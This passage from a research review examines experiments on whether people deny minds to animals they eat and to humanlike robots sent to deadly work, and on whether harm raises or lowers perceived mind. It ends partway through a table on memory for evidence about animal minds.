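Another possible explanation is self-perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behaviour. A student who notices that she has agreed to eat lamb might conclude that she can't think very highly of sheep. Vaidis and colleagues reject this explanation for their own result because self-perception doesn't involve discomfort, and their students felt some. But writing in favour of something one opposes could be unpleasant without that discomfort causing a change in attitude.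 The evidence for discomfort is even weaker in the roast meat experiment.

The older studies are a reason for caution about the size of the effect. The roast meat experiment had about 60 students in each group, more than nearly all of the induced-compliance studies, and having the students rate animals twice made it more precise. But Sleegers and colleagues recommend 86 per group, and an effect as small as the 0.26 in the large replication would take about 230 per group to detect reliably if each person gave only one rating.

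The replication also makes it harder to tell dissonance from moral disengagement. If free choice doesn't strengthen dissonance in the standard experiment, then a study would no longer count against dissonance by finding that students who had to eat lamb saw as little mind in sheep as students who chose to. The two explanations would still differ only on discomfort, which researchers have measured least well. Mind denial can occur under either explanation. If students see less mind in sheep because they want to enjoy the lamb, their ratings reflect what is convenient for them, even if they never feel uncomfortable.

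## Do people deny mind to robots sent to do deadly work?

In an experiment with 519 people, those who read that a perfectly humanlike robot would die early working in a radioactive mine rated its ability to understand harm 7 to 9 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who did not. Moral concern for the robot fell about twice as far, and the lower ratings of its mind seem to explain only about a third of that fall. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the result to dissonance, but they didn't measure discomfort, and their participants neither used the robot nor chose its job.

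### Three descriptions of one robot

The experiment is the last of six in their preprint. The researchers registered it in advance, recruited 600 people online and ran it as follows:

1. Everyone imagined a near future in which people have built a perfectly humanlike robot.
2. They watched a video in which such a robot, actually a computer-generated avatar, introduced itself.
3. They read that people who had met the robot couldn't tell that it wasn't human. A third of the participants, chosen at random, read nothing more. Another third read that the robots' parts wear out over time, as human bodies do, until the robots die. The last third read that the robots work in places "too hazardous for humans", such as radioactive mines, where radiation damages them and they die early.
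4. On a single page, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with three statements about the robot's mind and four about how wrong it would be to mistreat it.
5. They answered a question that checked whether they had understood the description. The researchers excluded the 81 people who got it wrong.

The statements about mind were that the robot would grasp what wear and tear on its body meant for its existence, could understand when it was being harmed, and could contemplate its own existence and well-being. The moral statements were that it would be wrong to override the robot's will, to harm it when this was avoidable, to let it die when this was avoidable, and to exploit it for personal gain.

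| | Capacity to comprehend harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| Wears out naturally | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| Dies early in the mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

De Freitas and colleagues included the robots that wear out because any mention of death might have changed how people saw a robot. Mentioning that the robots wear out made no detectable difference to either rating (p = 0.633 and 0.574), so something about the mines other than the mention of death must have caused the drop in the third group.

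On comprehension, the mining robots scored 0.25 standard deviations below the robots with no further description and 0.30 below those that wore out. On moral concern, the differences were 0.57 and 0.50. In the large replication with cows and lambs, perceived mind dropped by 0.15 standard deviations of the ratings. The robot result is less precise. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 points for the 7-point drop in comprehension, and 10 to 22 for the 16-point drop in moral concern.

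The scores in the first row are low too. These participants had just read that the robot was mentally indistinguishable from a human, which implies that it would understand when someone was harming it. Yet on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it would. Many of them evidently didn't accept the description, even though nobody had mentioned a mine.

### How much of the lost concern passes through mind?

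De Freitas and colleagues use a mediation analysis to argue that the mine lowers people's view of the robot's mind, which then lowers their moral concern. Dividing the analysis's indirect effects by the drops in rated comprehension implies that people who rated the robot's comprehension one point higher tended to rate moral concern 0.58 points higher.

| Mining robots compared with | Fall in comprehension | Fall in concern by way of comprehension | Whole fall in concern | Share |
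|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 7.16 | 7.16 × 0.58 = 4.17 | 15.82 | 26% |
| Wears out naturally | 8.53 | 8.53 × 0.58 = 4.96 | 14.17 | 35% |

Comprehension would have had to fall by about 27 points to account for the whole 15.82 points. The estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.61 to 7.77 for the first indirect effect and 1.47 to 8.49 for the second. If the total falls are treated as exact, comprehension could account for as little as 4 per cent of the first fall or as much as 60 per cent of the second.

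Some of the remaining 9 to 12 points may also come from mind denial that the three statements didn't measure. For example, participants may have thought that the mining robot felt less pain. Or they may have thought its death more acceptable because it spares a human miner. One of the moral statements was that it would be wrong to let the robot die when this could be avoided, and in a radioactive mine, avoiding it might mean sending a person. Someone could disagree with that statement and still think that the robot understands exactly what is happening to it.

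The ratings fit the opposite order of events at least as well, in which reading about the mine first lowered moral concern and people then adjusted their view of the robot's mind to match. The published effect sizes imply that both ratings had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the slope between them is about 0.6 in either direction. If moral concern fell first, by 15.82 points, comprehension should then have fallen by about 9.5 points, and it fell by 7.16. In the comparison with robots that wear out, the predicted fall is 8.5 points and the actual fall was 8.53.

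Lower concern could therefore account for all of the drop in perceived mind, while lower perceived mind accounts for about a third of the drop in concern. As with the dried beef experiment, these figures don't show which fell first, but they give no reason to think it was perceived mind, as the dissonance account requires.

### Did anyone have a conflict to resolve?

The participants in this experiment only read about a robot that other people had sent to a mine. They didn't choose its job, and they weren't told they would gain anything from the mining. The students in the roast meat experiment, by contrast, had committed themselves by agreeing to eat the meat. The mining experiment is closer to the tree kangaroo experiment, where ratings also fell among people who had done nothing to the animal.

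Participants might have felt implicated because humans send the robots. If so, they should have felt worse after reading about the mine, and a few questions about mood before the ratings could have tested this. Average moral concern was also near the middle of the scale even without the mine, so some participants probably had little conflict to resolve.

Participants may also have simply inferred that these robots were made to understand less, which is a strong alternative to the dissonance explanation. A company that builds robots for radioactive mines has good reason not to give them a fear of death. This inference contradicts the description, but the low ratings in the other two groups suggest that many people didn't fully believe the description.

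A robot's job can indeed change how people see its mind when nobody harms it. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, asked 151 people in London libraries and cafés to rate robots from short descriptions. One group read about robots with social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company. A second read about robots with commercial jobs, such as selling things in a shop, and a third read about no job at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were:

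| | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Social job | 25.9 | 68.3 |
| Commercial job | 13.5 | 68.5 |
| No job mentioned | 11.6 | 64.6 |

People saw more emotion in the robots with social jobs than in the others, and about the same amount of cognition in all three kinds. In a second study, 50 people each rated all three kinds of robot, and the result was similar.

This only partly supports plain inference. Robots with commercial jobs weren't rated lower than robots with no job, although an average of 11.6 for emotion left little room for ratings to fall. The jobs also affected ratings of emotion but not cognition, while De Freitas and colleagues asked about understanding harm and contemplating one's existence, which sound more like cognition. On the other hand, their robot introduced itself on video and could hold long conversations, so participants may have pictured something like a companion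 until they read about the mine.

Researchers could rule out this inference by telling participants that a company makes a single model of robot and assigns each one at random to the mine or an office. The mining robots would then have the same minds as the others, so any difference in the ratings would have to come from the job. To test dissonance, researchers could also let half the participants decide where to send the robots.

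The three statements about mind are another problem. De Freitas and colleagues adapted them from the kangaroo study's questions about suffering, but understanding harm is different from suffering. A robot might know that its arm is damaged and feel nothing. If people want to feel better about a robot's death, its pain should be the first thing they deny, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask about pain.

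### What people deny when nobody is harmed

In the preprint's other five experiments, which involve no deadly work, people deny mind to robots much more strongly. In the second, 301 people saw a pharmacy employee and rated how much the employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul. Two groups saw the same photograph of a woman, but one read that she was human and the other that she was an advanced robot. The human scored 8.60 out of 10 and the robot 1.68. A third group saw Erica, a real robot that is recognisably a machine, and gave it 0.90, less than one point below the robot that looked exactly like a human.

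The table compares humans with perfectly humanlike robots in the four experiments that included both. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 10.

| Experiment | What people rated | Human | Perfectly humanlike robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own comfort | 7.01 | 5.67 |
| 2 | Consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 |
| 3 | Consciousness, a soul, empathy and experiencing meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 |
| 5 | Willingness to use and recommend a shop that employs it | 6.44 | 5.67 |

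In the second experiment, being a robot lowered the robot's rating by about 70 per cent of the scale. In the sixth, being sent to a mine lowered its ratings by 7 to 9 per cent of the scale. These figures describe different qualities, and someone may doubt that a robot has a soul but accept that it understands harm. Even so, most of the denial of mind to humanlike robots occurs when people have no harmful use to justify. Customers use a pharmacy robot in a sense, but selling medicine doesn't hurt it.

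De Freitas and colleagues call this tendency anti-robot speciesism. The idea goes back to *Speciesism* (2020), in which Bernd Schmitt, who also co-wrote the preprint, suggested that even perfect robots might face a bias that would hold back their use in shops and services. The preprint uses the term for a difference in moral weight and also for denying robots humanlike qualities in order to favour humans.

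The evidence for speciesism is that people's judgments follow biology. In the third experiment, participants rated how much the shop worker was a living, biological being. The robot scored 0.95 and the human 7.62. Participants who saw the worker as less biological tended to attribute less consciousness, soul, empathy and sense of meaning to it, and those who attributed less of these were less keen on the shop. But these results also fit a sincere belief that only living things are conscious, which would lead people to deny the robot a mind even if they had no motive to.

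The fifth experiment came closer to measuring speciesism. Two days before rating the shop worker, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Of the 610 in the final sample, the 65 per cent who scored highest rated the shop 1.27 points lower if the worker was a robot. The others showed no significant difference. The speciesism score also made no significant difference among another group, who first believed that the worker was human and then learned that it was a robot (p = 0.738). All these ratings concerned shopping, so they don't show whether speciesism makes people see less mind in robots.

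A general preference for humans can't by itself explain the effect of the mine, because all three groups in the sixth experiment rated robots. But the wording may have triggered that preference. The mining text contrasted robots with humans by saying they were sent where humans can't safely go, while the text about wearing out compared them to humans. Robots with no further description scored about the same as those that wore out, so if the wording mattered, the effect came from the contrast in the mining text.

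### Does more mind bring more moral concern?

The mediation analysis assumes that seeing less mind in a robot makes people less concerned about it. Researchers can test this directly by changing how they describe a machine's mind. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar in their fourth experiment, in which 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Belief in conscious robots averaged 6.36 out of 10 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. The first group also felt more comfortable about shopping and eating where a robot worked. Participants then chose between two charities, which was the closest the experiment came to measuring moral concern. Half of the first group chose the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, compared with 40 per cent of the second, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.201).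 The researchers had presented the charity as promoting humanlike robots, so the choice didn't measure moral concern alone.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) measured moral concern across four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether Corion could act independently and set its own goals. In the second, half the participants read that Corion had feelings and took intense pleasure in a cool breeze, and the other half read that it felt nothing. Everyone also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. They then rated Corion's mind and how people should treat robots and AI systems.

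| What the researchers varied | People | Rise in Corion's perceived mind (0–100) | Rise in moral concern (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 254 | 28.5 (d = 1.47) | 0.63 (d = 0.44) |
| Sentience | 256 | 44.7 (d = 2.14) | 0.34 (d = 0.24) |

People saw far more mind in Corion when it was described as sentient, but moral concern was only a third of a point higher, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.054). On a second scale, which measured whether people thought considerations of fairness apply to AI, the increase was about as small but significant (d = 0.26).

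These results suggest a weaker link between perceived mind and moral concern than the mining experiment did. On 100-point scales, each extra point of perceived mind went with 0.13 points more moral concern when sentience varied and 0.37 when autonomy varied, compared with 0.58 in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. With the smaller slopes, a 7.16-point fall in comprehension would account for 1 to 3 points of the 15.82-point fall in moral concern, instead of 4.17.

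The comparison is rough because the moral questions were about robots and AI in general. Someone might decide that Corion deserves better without changing their view of chatbots, so the smaller slopes probably understate the link. The slope of 0.58 probably overstates it, since people who like robots tend to give them high ratings for both mind and moral claims.

Pauketat and colleagues varied both sentience and autonomy in each of their last two experiments. Each trait increased moral concern, but in the larger experiment, with 1,451 people, participants did not show detectably more concern for Corion when it had both traits than when it had only one. If this holds generally, people might care almost as much about a robot that seems slightly less able to understand harm, as long as it still seems to have other capacities.

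### Which robot would it be worse to harm?

A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between descriptions that vary in many ways at once, gives stronger evidence that described capacities matter. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 Americans pairs of artificial beings and asked which would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices between descriptions that covered seven of 11 features, with the details varied at random. The researchers described what the beings did rather than what they felt, so that people who think machines can't have feelings could still answer.

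The table gives the results from an earlier version of the paper, *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*. Unless otherwise noted, it compares beings that have the feature "to a great extent" with beings that don't have it at all.

| Feature | Change in the chance that people choose the being (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | +24 |
| Expresses emotions | +22 |
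| Recognises emotions | +18 |
| Cooperates with humans | +18 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | +16 |
| Tries to avoid damage | +12 |
| Acts autonomously | +11 |
| Uses human language | +11 |
| Runs a complex program | +9 |
| Very intelligent, compared with somewhat intelligent | +8 |
| Subject of scientific experiments, compared with companionship | −8 |
| Works for a business, compared with companionship | −10 |
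| Provides entertainment, compared with companionship | −12 |

Emotion matters a good deal, as one would expect if moral concern depends on perceived mind. People had to choose one of the two beings even if they thought harming either would be fine, so the figures measure which being they ranked higher, not how much they cared about it. Trying to avoid damage, the feature closest to understanding harm, had about half the effect of acting on moral judgments. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may not have taken avoiding damage as a sign of pain.

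A being's purpose also made a difference, even though the researchers varied it independently of the other features. This fits the mining experiment, where the robot's comprehension of harm didn't account for most of the lost concern. It doesn't prove that purpose matters apart from mind, because participants saw only seven features and may have guessed at the rest, for example by assuming that a companion feels more than an office robot that behaves the same way.

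Participants showed the subjects of scientific experiments no less moral concern than the entertainers or the business robots. If people withheld concern to excuse a harmful use, the experimental subjects should have received the least, because their purpose most suggests harm. People seem instead to have given extra concern to companions and treated the other purposes much alike. The mining robot may have lost concern in the same way, because participants stopped picturing it as a companion.

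## Why do some studies find that harm makes a machine seem to have more mind?

People sometimes see more mind in a robot after someone harms it, the opposite of mind denial. The usual explanation is that people expect a wrong to have a victim who can feel it, so they start to see a mistreated machine as able to feel. Both effects could occur if bystanders, who have nothing to excuse, react differently from people who share responsibility for the harm. But the most direct test of that idea used a human victim and measured how guilty she seemed, not how much mind people saw in her.

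### A wrong needs a victim

In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) distinguish between moral agents, who do good or evil, and moral patients, who have it done to them. Across seven studies, people tended to see someone as either an agent or a patient. They judged those who did good or evil to be less vulnerable to it, and those who received it to be less capable of doing it. The two roles correspond to the two groups of mental capacities, since an agent has to plan and act, and a patient has to feel.

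Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand every moral wrong as one mind making another suffer. If either mind seems to be missing, people infer it, a process called dyadic completion. For example, someone who sees a man kick a robot and thinks it is wrong has a wrongdoer but no obvious victim. She can supply the victim by deciding that the robot can suffer.

In dyadic completion, an act first seems wrong, and people then see more mind in its victim. According to the dissonance account, the change in perceived mind comes first. A meat eater sees less mind in a lamb, and killing it then seems less wrong.

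In four experiments reported in *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found that people attributed more mind to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse, all of which most people consider unconscious, if someone had intentionally harmed it. For example, people who read that a nurse had deliberately unplugged a vegetative patient's food supply saw more mind in the patient than people who read that she had done her job satisfactorily, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. Ward and colleagues call this effect the harm-made mind and regard it as a mistake, because people infer from apparent harm that someone must be there to experience it.

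In a fifth experiment, the victims were conscious, and people saw less mind in them after the harm. Ward and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how much mind a victim seemed to have beforehand. This could explain much of the evidence for mind denial without appealing to dissonance. Cows and lambs scored above the middle of the scale before participants read about the abattoir, and De Freitas and colleagues described their robot as mentally indistinguishable from a human. But it can't explain the roast meat experiment, in which only the students who expected to eat meat lowered their ratings.

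The reversal may also come from uncertainty. A story about cruelty might make people less sure of their answers, and unsure people often choose numbers near the middle of a scale. That would raise ratings of a corpse and lower ratings of a conscious person. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, raise a related concern, that ratings of the unconscious victims may have started too near the bottom of the scale, and ratings of the conscious ones too near the top, for a fair test.

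They also note that Ward and colleagues combined agency and experience into a single score. According to typecasting theory, a victim should seem more able to feel but less able to act, and a combined score can't show whether both changes occurred.

### A burned face, a taser and a flower

Küster and Swiderska used pictures instead of stories. Each of their 253 participants saw one of eight computer-generated images of a human or robotic figure. The figure's face was either burned or unharmed, and someone was either pointing a taser at it or offering it a flower. Participants rated the figure from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, including feelings, hunger, fear and being conscious of itself. The table gives the average ratings.

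| | Burned | Unharmed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human figure, taser | 4.42 | 4.19 | 0.23 |
| Human figure, flower | 5.37 | 4.05 | 1.32 |
| Robotic figure, taser | 2.28 | 2.00 | 0.28 |
| Robotic figure, flower | 2.42 | 2.26 | 0.16 |

Overall, the burn raised ratings by about half a point (p = 0.01). Küster and Swiderska conclude that harm made both kinds of figure seem to have more mind, because they found no significant difference between the two increases (p = 0.139). But the average increase was 0.78 points for the human figure and 0.22 for the robot. The published standard deviations imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.7 for the robot's increase, so the experiment doesn't establish that harm made the robot seem to have more mind.

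The result for the human figure contradicts the fifth experiment of Ward and colleagues, in which people attributed less mind to conscious victims when they were harmed. The figure's mind ratings started near the middle of the scale, so they had room to fall, and Küster and Swiderska had predicted a drop based on typecasting. They concede that some participants may have seen the figure as another artificial being rather than a person.

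The results for the taser and the flower are also awkward for the theory. If people attribute more mind to a figure because they see it being wronged, the burned figures facing a taser should have gained the most. But the burned human with the flower gained the most, although this could be chance, because the gains didn't differ significantly. On average, the taser and the flower produced similar ratings (p = 0.113). Küster and Swiderska point out that typecasting theory can accommodate this, since kindness, like cruelty, needs a recipient. However, every picture contained a taser or a flower, so a burned face alone might have raised the ratings as much. In that case, people were responding to an injury and not to a moral act.

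Participants also rated the figure's capacity for pain and their own empathy with it. In a mediation analysis, pain accounted for 0.30 points of the burn's effect on perceived mind and empathy for 0.25, which together make up the whole half-point effect. The result for pain is less informative than it sounds, because someone who thinks a robot can feel pain has already attributed some mind to it. Empathy is more clearly a separate reaction, but people may empathise more easily with a robot because they already see feelings in it.

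The robot's gain may have been small partly because few people thought it was being wronged. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), participants rated pointing a taser at the robot at 3.63, just below the midpoint, and pointing it at the human at 2.29.

Typecasting theory predicts people's judgments less well when the robot does the harm. The theory implies that a wrongdoer should seem to have more agency, but in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), Swiderska and Küster report that people consistently attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. They interpret this as dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to those who behave badly.

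### Bystanders and accomplices

Gray and Wegner (2010), in *Torture and judgments of guilt*, tested whether a person's role decides which theory applies. They expected dissonance in people close to a harmful act and typecasting in people at a distance. The experiment, with 82 participants after exclusions, ran as follows:

1. Participants learned that a woman had rolled an eight-sided die with nobody watching and reported an 8, which paid her $5.50 and her partner nothing. She might have been lying.
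2. The experimenters had her hold her hand in ice water for 80 seconds, on the grounds that stress often makes people confess.
3. Some participants met her briefly and then listened from the next room. The others heard a recording of what they took to be an earlier session.
4. Within each group, some heard her whimper throughout and others heard her bear the cold calmly.
5. They judged how likely it was that she had cheated and lied, and how immoral she was.

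The woman was an actor. The table shows how guilty she seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | She whimpered | She stayed calm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listened from the next room | 3.10 | 2.43 | 0.67 |
| Heard a recording | 2.35 | 2.83 | −0.48 |

Participants next door thought the woman guiltier if she suffered more, while those who heard the recording thought her less guilty. Both differences were significant, and so was the contrast between them (p < 0.005). Gray and Wegner argue that people who feel complicit want to believe she deserved to suffer, whereas people at a distance see her as a victim and find it hard to think of her as a wrongdoer.

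But the people next door had not hurt her and gained nothing from her pain. They had also met her and believed she was suffering at that moment, and either fact might have changed their judgment. Gray and Wegner had 18 other people confirm that the close role looked more complicit, but they do not report measuring whether the participants themselves felt complicit or uncomfortable.

Judging someone guilty is also different from denying them a mind, because a cheat has to understand the rules and decide to break them. The people next door may therefore have excused the use of ice water on the woman by attributing more agency to her, much as some people blamed turtles for eating plastic straws. This excuse is harder to make for a mining robot, which has done nothing to deserve radiation damage.

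Distance is not the whole explanation. Participants in the experiments on the mining robot and the tree kangaroo were at least as far from the harm as those who heard the recording, so distance alone should have led them to see more mind in the victim, but they saw less.

### Useful harm and malicious harm

The purpose of the harm fits the results better. The nurse had no good reason to starve her patient, while hunters eat the kangaroo and the mining robot does work that would endanger a person. If people attribute mind to a victim only when an act seems wrong to them, they may not do so when the harm has an obvious use. Comparing the taser with the flower doesn't test this idea, because offering a burned robot a flower isn't an example of useful harm.

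Whether people see the harm or only read about it explains less of the difference between studies. Ward and colleagues used written stories and found that harm increased perceived mind, while Tan and colleagues showed people a picture of slaughter and found a decrease.

The researchers also asked about different parts of the mind. Küster and Swiderska asked mostly about feelings, whereas the questions about the mining robot were more about thinking. Someone could believe both that the radiation hurts the robot and that the robot doesn't understand what is happening to it. Typecasting theory suggests this combination, since victims should seem more able to feel and less able to act. But the theory doesn't explain why moral concern for the robot fell so far, because a victim should be a being that people can wrong.

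One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Everyone would read about the same robot with the same burns, and the researchers would vary two things:

| | Participants chose to send the robot | Someone else sent it |
|---|---|---|
| It burned while searching for survivors | Dissonance predicts less mind | Neither theory predicts much change |
| Someone burned it for fun | The two theories predict opposite changes | Typecasting predicts more feeling |

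Participants would rate the robot's capacity for pain and for planning separately, and another group would read about the robot without any burns. In the lower left cell, participants would have to know the risk when they sent the robot, because otherwise they could blame the other person entirely. Their ratings would show which tendency is stronger when a person has both a victim to sympathise with and a decision to excuse.

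### Dissonance that increases perceived mind

Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, report that people who felt more cognitive dissonance attributed more mind to a robot. They use the term "in a slightly different sense", so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the mind denial account. They mean an awareness of concepts that conflict with each other or with experience, often with some discomfort. Someone who believes that machines have no intentions would experience this conflict on seeing a robot apparently offer a woman her lost keys. The observer can reduce the conflict by deciding that the robot does have intentions, and has nothing to justify because they haven't harmed or used it.

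In the first experiment, 122 Americans wrote a few sentences on why someone might, or might not, believe in God. They then watched a 34-second video in which a woman finds a door locked, looks for her keys and turns to see a small robot holding a key ring. They rated the robot's mind and how much they agreed with six statements about their own answers, such as "Sometimes I was uncomfortable answering these questions".

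Participants who reported more dissonance saw more mind in the robot (a coefficient of 0.29). But the writing task, which was meant to create dissonance, had no detectable effect on it. The experiment therefore shows that dissonance and perceived mind are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Dissonance was also low, averaging 2.02 on a 7-point scale.

The second experiment, with 115 people, added essays about whether baseball is America's national sport. Baker and colleagues measured dissonance separately for the previous days and weeks, the essay, and the robot. Dissonance about the essay and about the robot predicted higher ratings of the robot's mind (0.24 and 0.22), but dissonance in ordinary life did not. Since people reported their feelings about the essay before they saw the video, rating the robot can't have caused those feelings.

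Some of the link may arise because some participants tended to agree with whatever they read. Two of the six statements were worded in the opposite direction, such as "I was always certain about my responses", and these two had the weakest relation to perceived mind, as would be expected if this explanation were right. The lack of a link for dissonance in ordinary life is evidence against it, but not conclusive evidence, because the analysis included the two later measures at the same time.

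Baker and colleagues describe an earlier study by Daniel Levin and colleagues that found the reverse. Participants worked with a robot in a simulated hazardous materials emergency, moving among pretend victims and radioing reports on their condition. Those who felt more dissonance attributed less intention to computers. Baker and colleagues think the participants were disappointed, because the robot couldn't perceive its surroundings and they had to report what it missed. The result does not look like mind denial, because although the setting was supposed to be dangerous, nothing in the description suggests that anyone thought the work was harming the robot.

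Both processes are dissonance in Festinger's broad sense, in which any two beliefs can conflict, but they differ in what would relieve the conflict. A meat eater needs a belief that makes eating lamb acceptable, so she should attribute less mind to the lamb. A person puzzled by a robot needs a belief that makes sense of it, so she could attribute more or less mind to it, depending on whether it does more or less than she expected. The results of Baker and colleagues therefore aren't evidence for or against mind denial.

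### People who use robots

Soldiers who clear explosives with robots are the closest real counterpart to the owners of the radioactive mine described by De Freitas and colleagues. They send machines to be blown up, which makes them safer. Citing a 2007 Washington Post article by Joel Garreau, Küster and Swiderska note that such soldiers can develop surprisingly strong feelings for the robots and were affected by seeing one torn apart. If benefiting from harm makes people see less mind, one might expect these soldiers to be unusually detached.

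The soldiers may still not be a counterexample. Attachment isn't the same as mind attribution, and people grow fond of old cars without thinking they feel anything. A soldier also has a strong reason to send the robot, since otherwise a person might have to go. Like Festinger's students who were paid $20, he may therefore have little conflict to reduce, however fond of the robot he is. An owner who wore out robots to save a little money would have less justification and more reason to deny them a mind. The evidence is also anecdotal, and newspapers have more reason to report on a soldier who mourns a robot than on one who orders a replacement.

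People who see a robot being mistreated often side with the robot. Küster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, describe the outrage over videos in which people struck a humanoid robot with a hockey stick and kicked a four-legged one called Spot. One viewer felt sorry for Spot because it looked so much like a dog. Typecasting theory would predict these viewers' sympathy, since they had no part in the mistreatment and nothing to gain from it. But Spot's resemblance to a dog may be enough to explain the sympathy it received.

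Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel found in *Pay Them No Mind* that changing how much mind people consciously saw in a robot changed how acceptable they considered its abuse, but the results for automatic, less conscious impressions of mind were inconclusive. They also examined whether participants would humiliate a robot themselves, which is a different kind of harm from wearing one out in a mine. Humiliation is pointless unless the victim can feel humiliated, so a bully has some reason to see more mind in a robot, while a mine owner wants the ore and would find it more convenient if the robot felt nothing.

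None of this shows that people who use robots more see less mind in them. Chatbots have many more regular users than robots do, but a simple correlation between use and perceived mind would be hard to interpret. The dissonance account predicts that heavier users will see less mind in a chatbot only if they think using it might harm it, and someone who asks for a recipe probably doesn't. People who think a chatbot has feelings may also be more likely to seek its company, so heavy users could see more mind in it even if dissonance led some of them to deny it a mind. Frequent use also shows people more of a chatbot's fluency and its mistakes, which could change how much mind they see in it.

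A more informative study would give users a reason to feel conflicted. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of users that long conversations might distress a chatbot, and tell the rest that these conversations might slow it down. If people deny mind to protect a habit, the warning about distress should lower perceived mind most among those who would find long conversations hardest to give up.

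## Are the lowered judgments mistaken, and do facts correct them?

No experiment has shown that meat eaters underestimate the minds of cows and pigs, because nobody knows how much mind these animals have. Researchers have instead tested whether people treat evidence about animals' minds fairly. The results are mixed, and the clearest error is about as common among vegetarians as among meat eaters.

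A self-serving belief can be true. Suppose a man who loves oysters decides that they feel nothing so that he can keep eating them. If he has never looked at any evidence, his belief is unjustified, but oysters have no brain, so he may well be right. A marine biologist who also loves oysters could hold the same belief for good reasons. A woman who has never eaten fish may believe a teacher who told her that fish feel no pain. She has no motive to believe this and had some reason to trust the teacher, but her belief may be false.

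Whether a judgment is motivated, whether it is unjustified and whether it is false are separate questions. The experiments on slaughter, roast meat and mining robots mainly provide evidence about whether judgments are motivated. Even if people gave an animal bound for slaughter lower ratings only because they wanted to excuse eating meat, the lower ratings could be closer to the truth.

### Measuring scepticism with Bayes' theorem

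Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Changing minds about minds*, replaced the question of whether beliefs about animals are true with the question of whether they fit the available evidence. They ran five studies with 2,417 people in the United Kingdom. The basic task had three steps:

1. Participants said how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that pigs have each of 16 capacities, such as empathy, planning and tool use.
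2. After each answer, they received a hint that pigs do or do not have the capacity. They knew that a hint had a two-thirds chance of being right.
3. They went through all 16 capacities again and gave new answers.

Bayes' theorem gives the answer that each person should have reached from their own starting point. If someone is 60 per cent sure that pigs feel empathy and the hint says they do, the new answer should be 75:

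(0.60 × 2/3) / (0.60 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3) = 0.75

If the hint is that they don't, the two fractions swap places and the answer should be about 43. Someone who moves only to 65 after the first hint, or all the way to 35 after the second, is too sceptical by this standard.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how far people went beyond the correct answer (positive) or fell short of it (negative). In the study of pigs and dogs, participants judged whether statements about the animals were true, and half of the statements were claims that the animal lacked an ability.

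| Participants and what they judged | Hint in favour of mind | Hint against mind |
|---|---|---|
| 401 meat eaters, pigs | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 400 vegetarians and vegans, pigs | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| 406 meat eaters, pigs | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| 610 meat eaters, statements that pigs or dogs have an ability | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| The same people, statements that they lack one | −0.14 | −0.03 (not significant) |
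| 600 adults, half judging an invented animal | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| The other half, judging an invented human group | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.18 |

People consistently changed their judgments too little when a hint suggested that an animal had a mind, and in most comparisons they changed them too much when a hint counted against this.

A general tendency to give lower answers the second time would produce much the same pattern, as it might have in the slaughter experiments. The study of pigs and dogs makes this unlikely, because it included statements that pigs lack an ability. A lower second answer to those statements means more belief in the pig's mind, yet people still moved too little in that direction. Distrust of the favourable hints doesn't explain the pattern either. In the third study, people guessed that 74 per cent of favourable hints and 66 per cent of unfavourable ones were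 right, so by their own estimates they should have moved further towards belief in the pig's mind.

This is good evidence that people handled the information in an unjustified way, but not that a motive connected with meat led them to do so. Meat eaters were no more sceptical than vegetarians, and no more sceptical about pigs than about dogs. Both differences should have appeared if a wish to eat pork caused the scepticism. Leach and colleagues suggest that it may be left over from a long history of assuming that animals have no minds.

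Their standard also measures how people change their beliefs, not how accurate the resulting beliefs are. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that pigs recognise themselves in a mirror, a statement the researchers list as false. By Bayes' theorem, she should drop to about 90 per cent after an unfavourable hint. If she drops to 70, she has been too sceptical, but she is closer to the truth than she would have been at 90.

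### What people remember about pigs and pets

In *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tested memory, because what people recall can be checked against what they read. Participants read an article with 16 statements about an animal. Eight were favourable, saying that the animal had an ability, such as using a stick to get food out of a hole, and eight were unfavourable, saying that it lacked one. A few minutes later, participants wrote down everything they could remember. The table shows how much more favourable than unfavourable evidence meat eaters recalled, as Cohen's d.

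| Animals | People | Animals that people care for | Animals that people eat |
|---|---|---|---|
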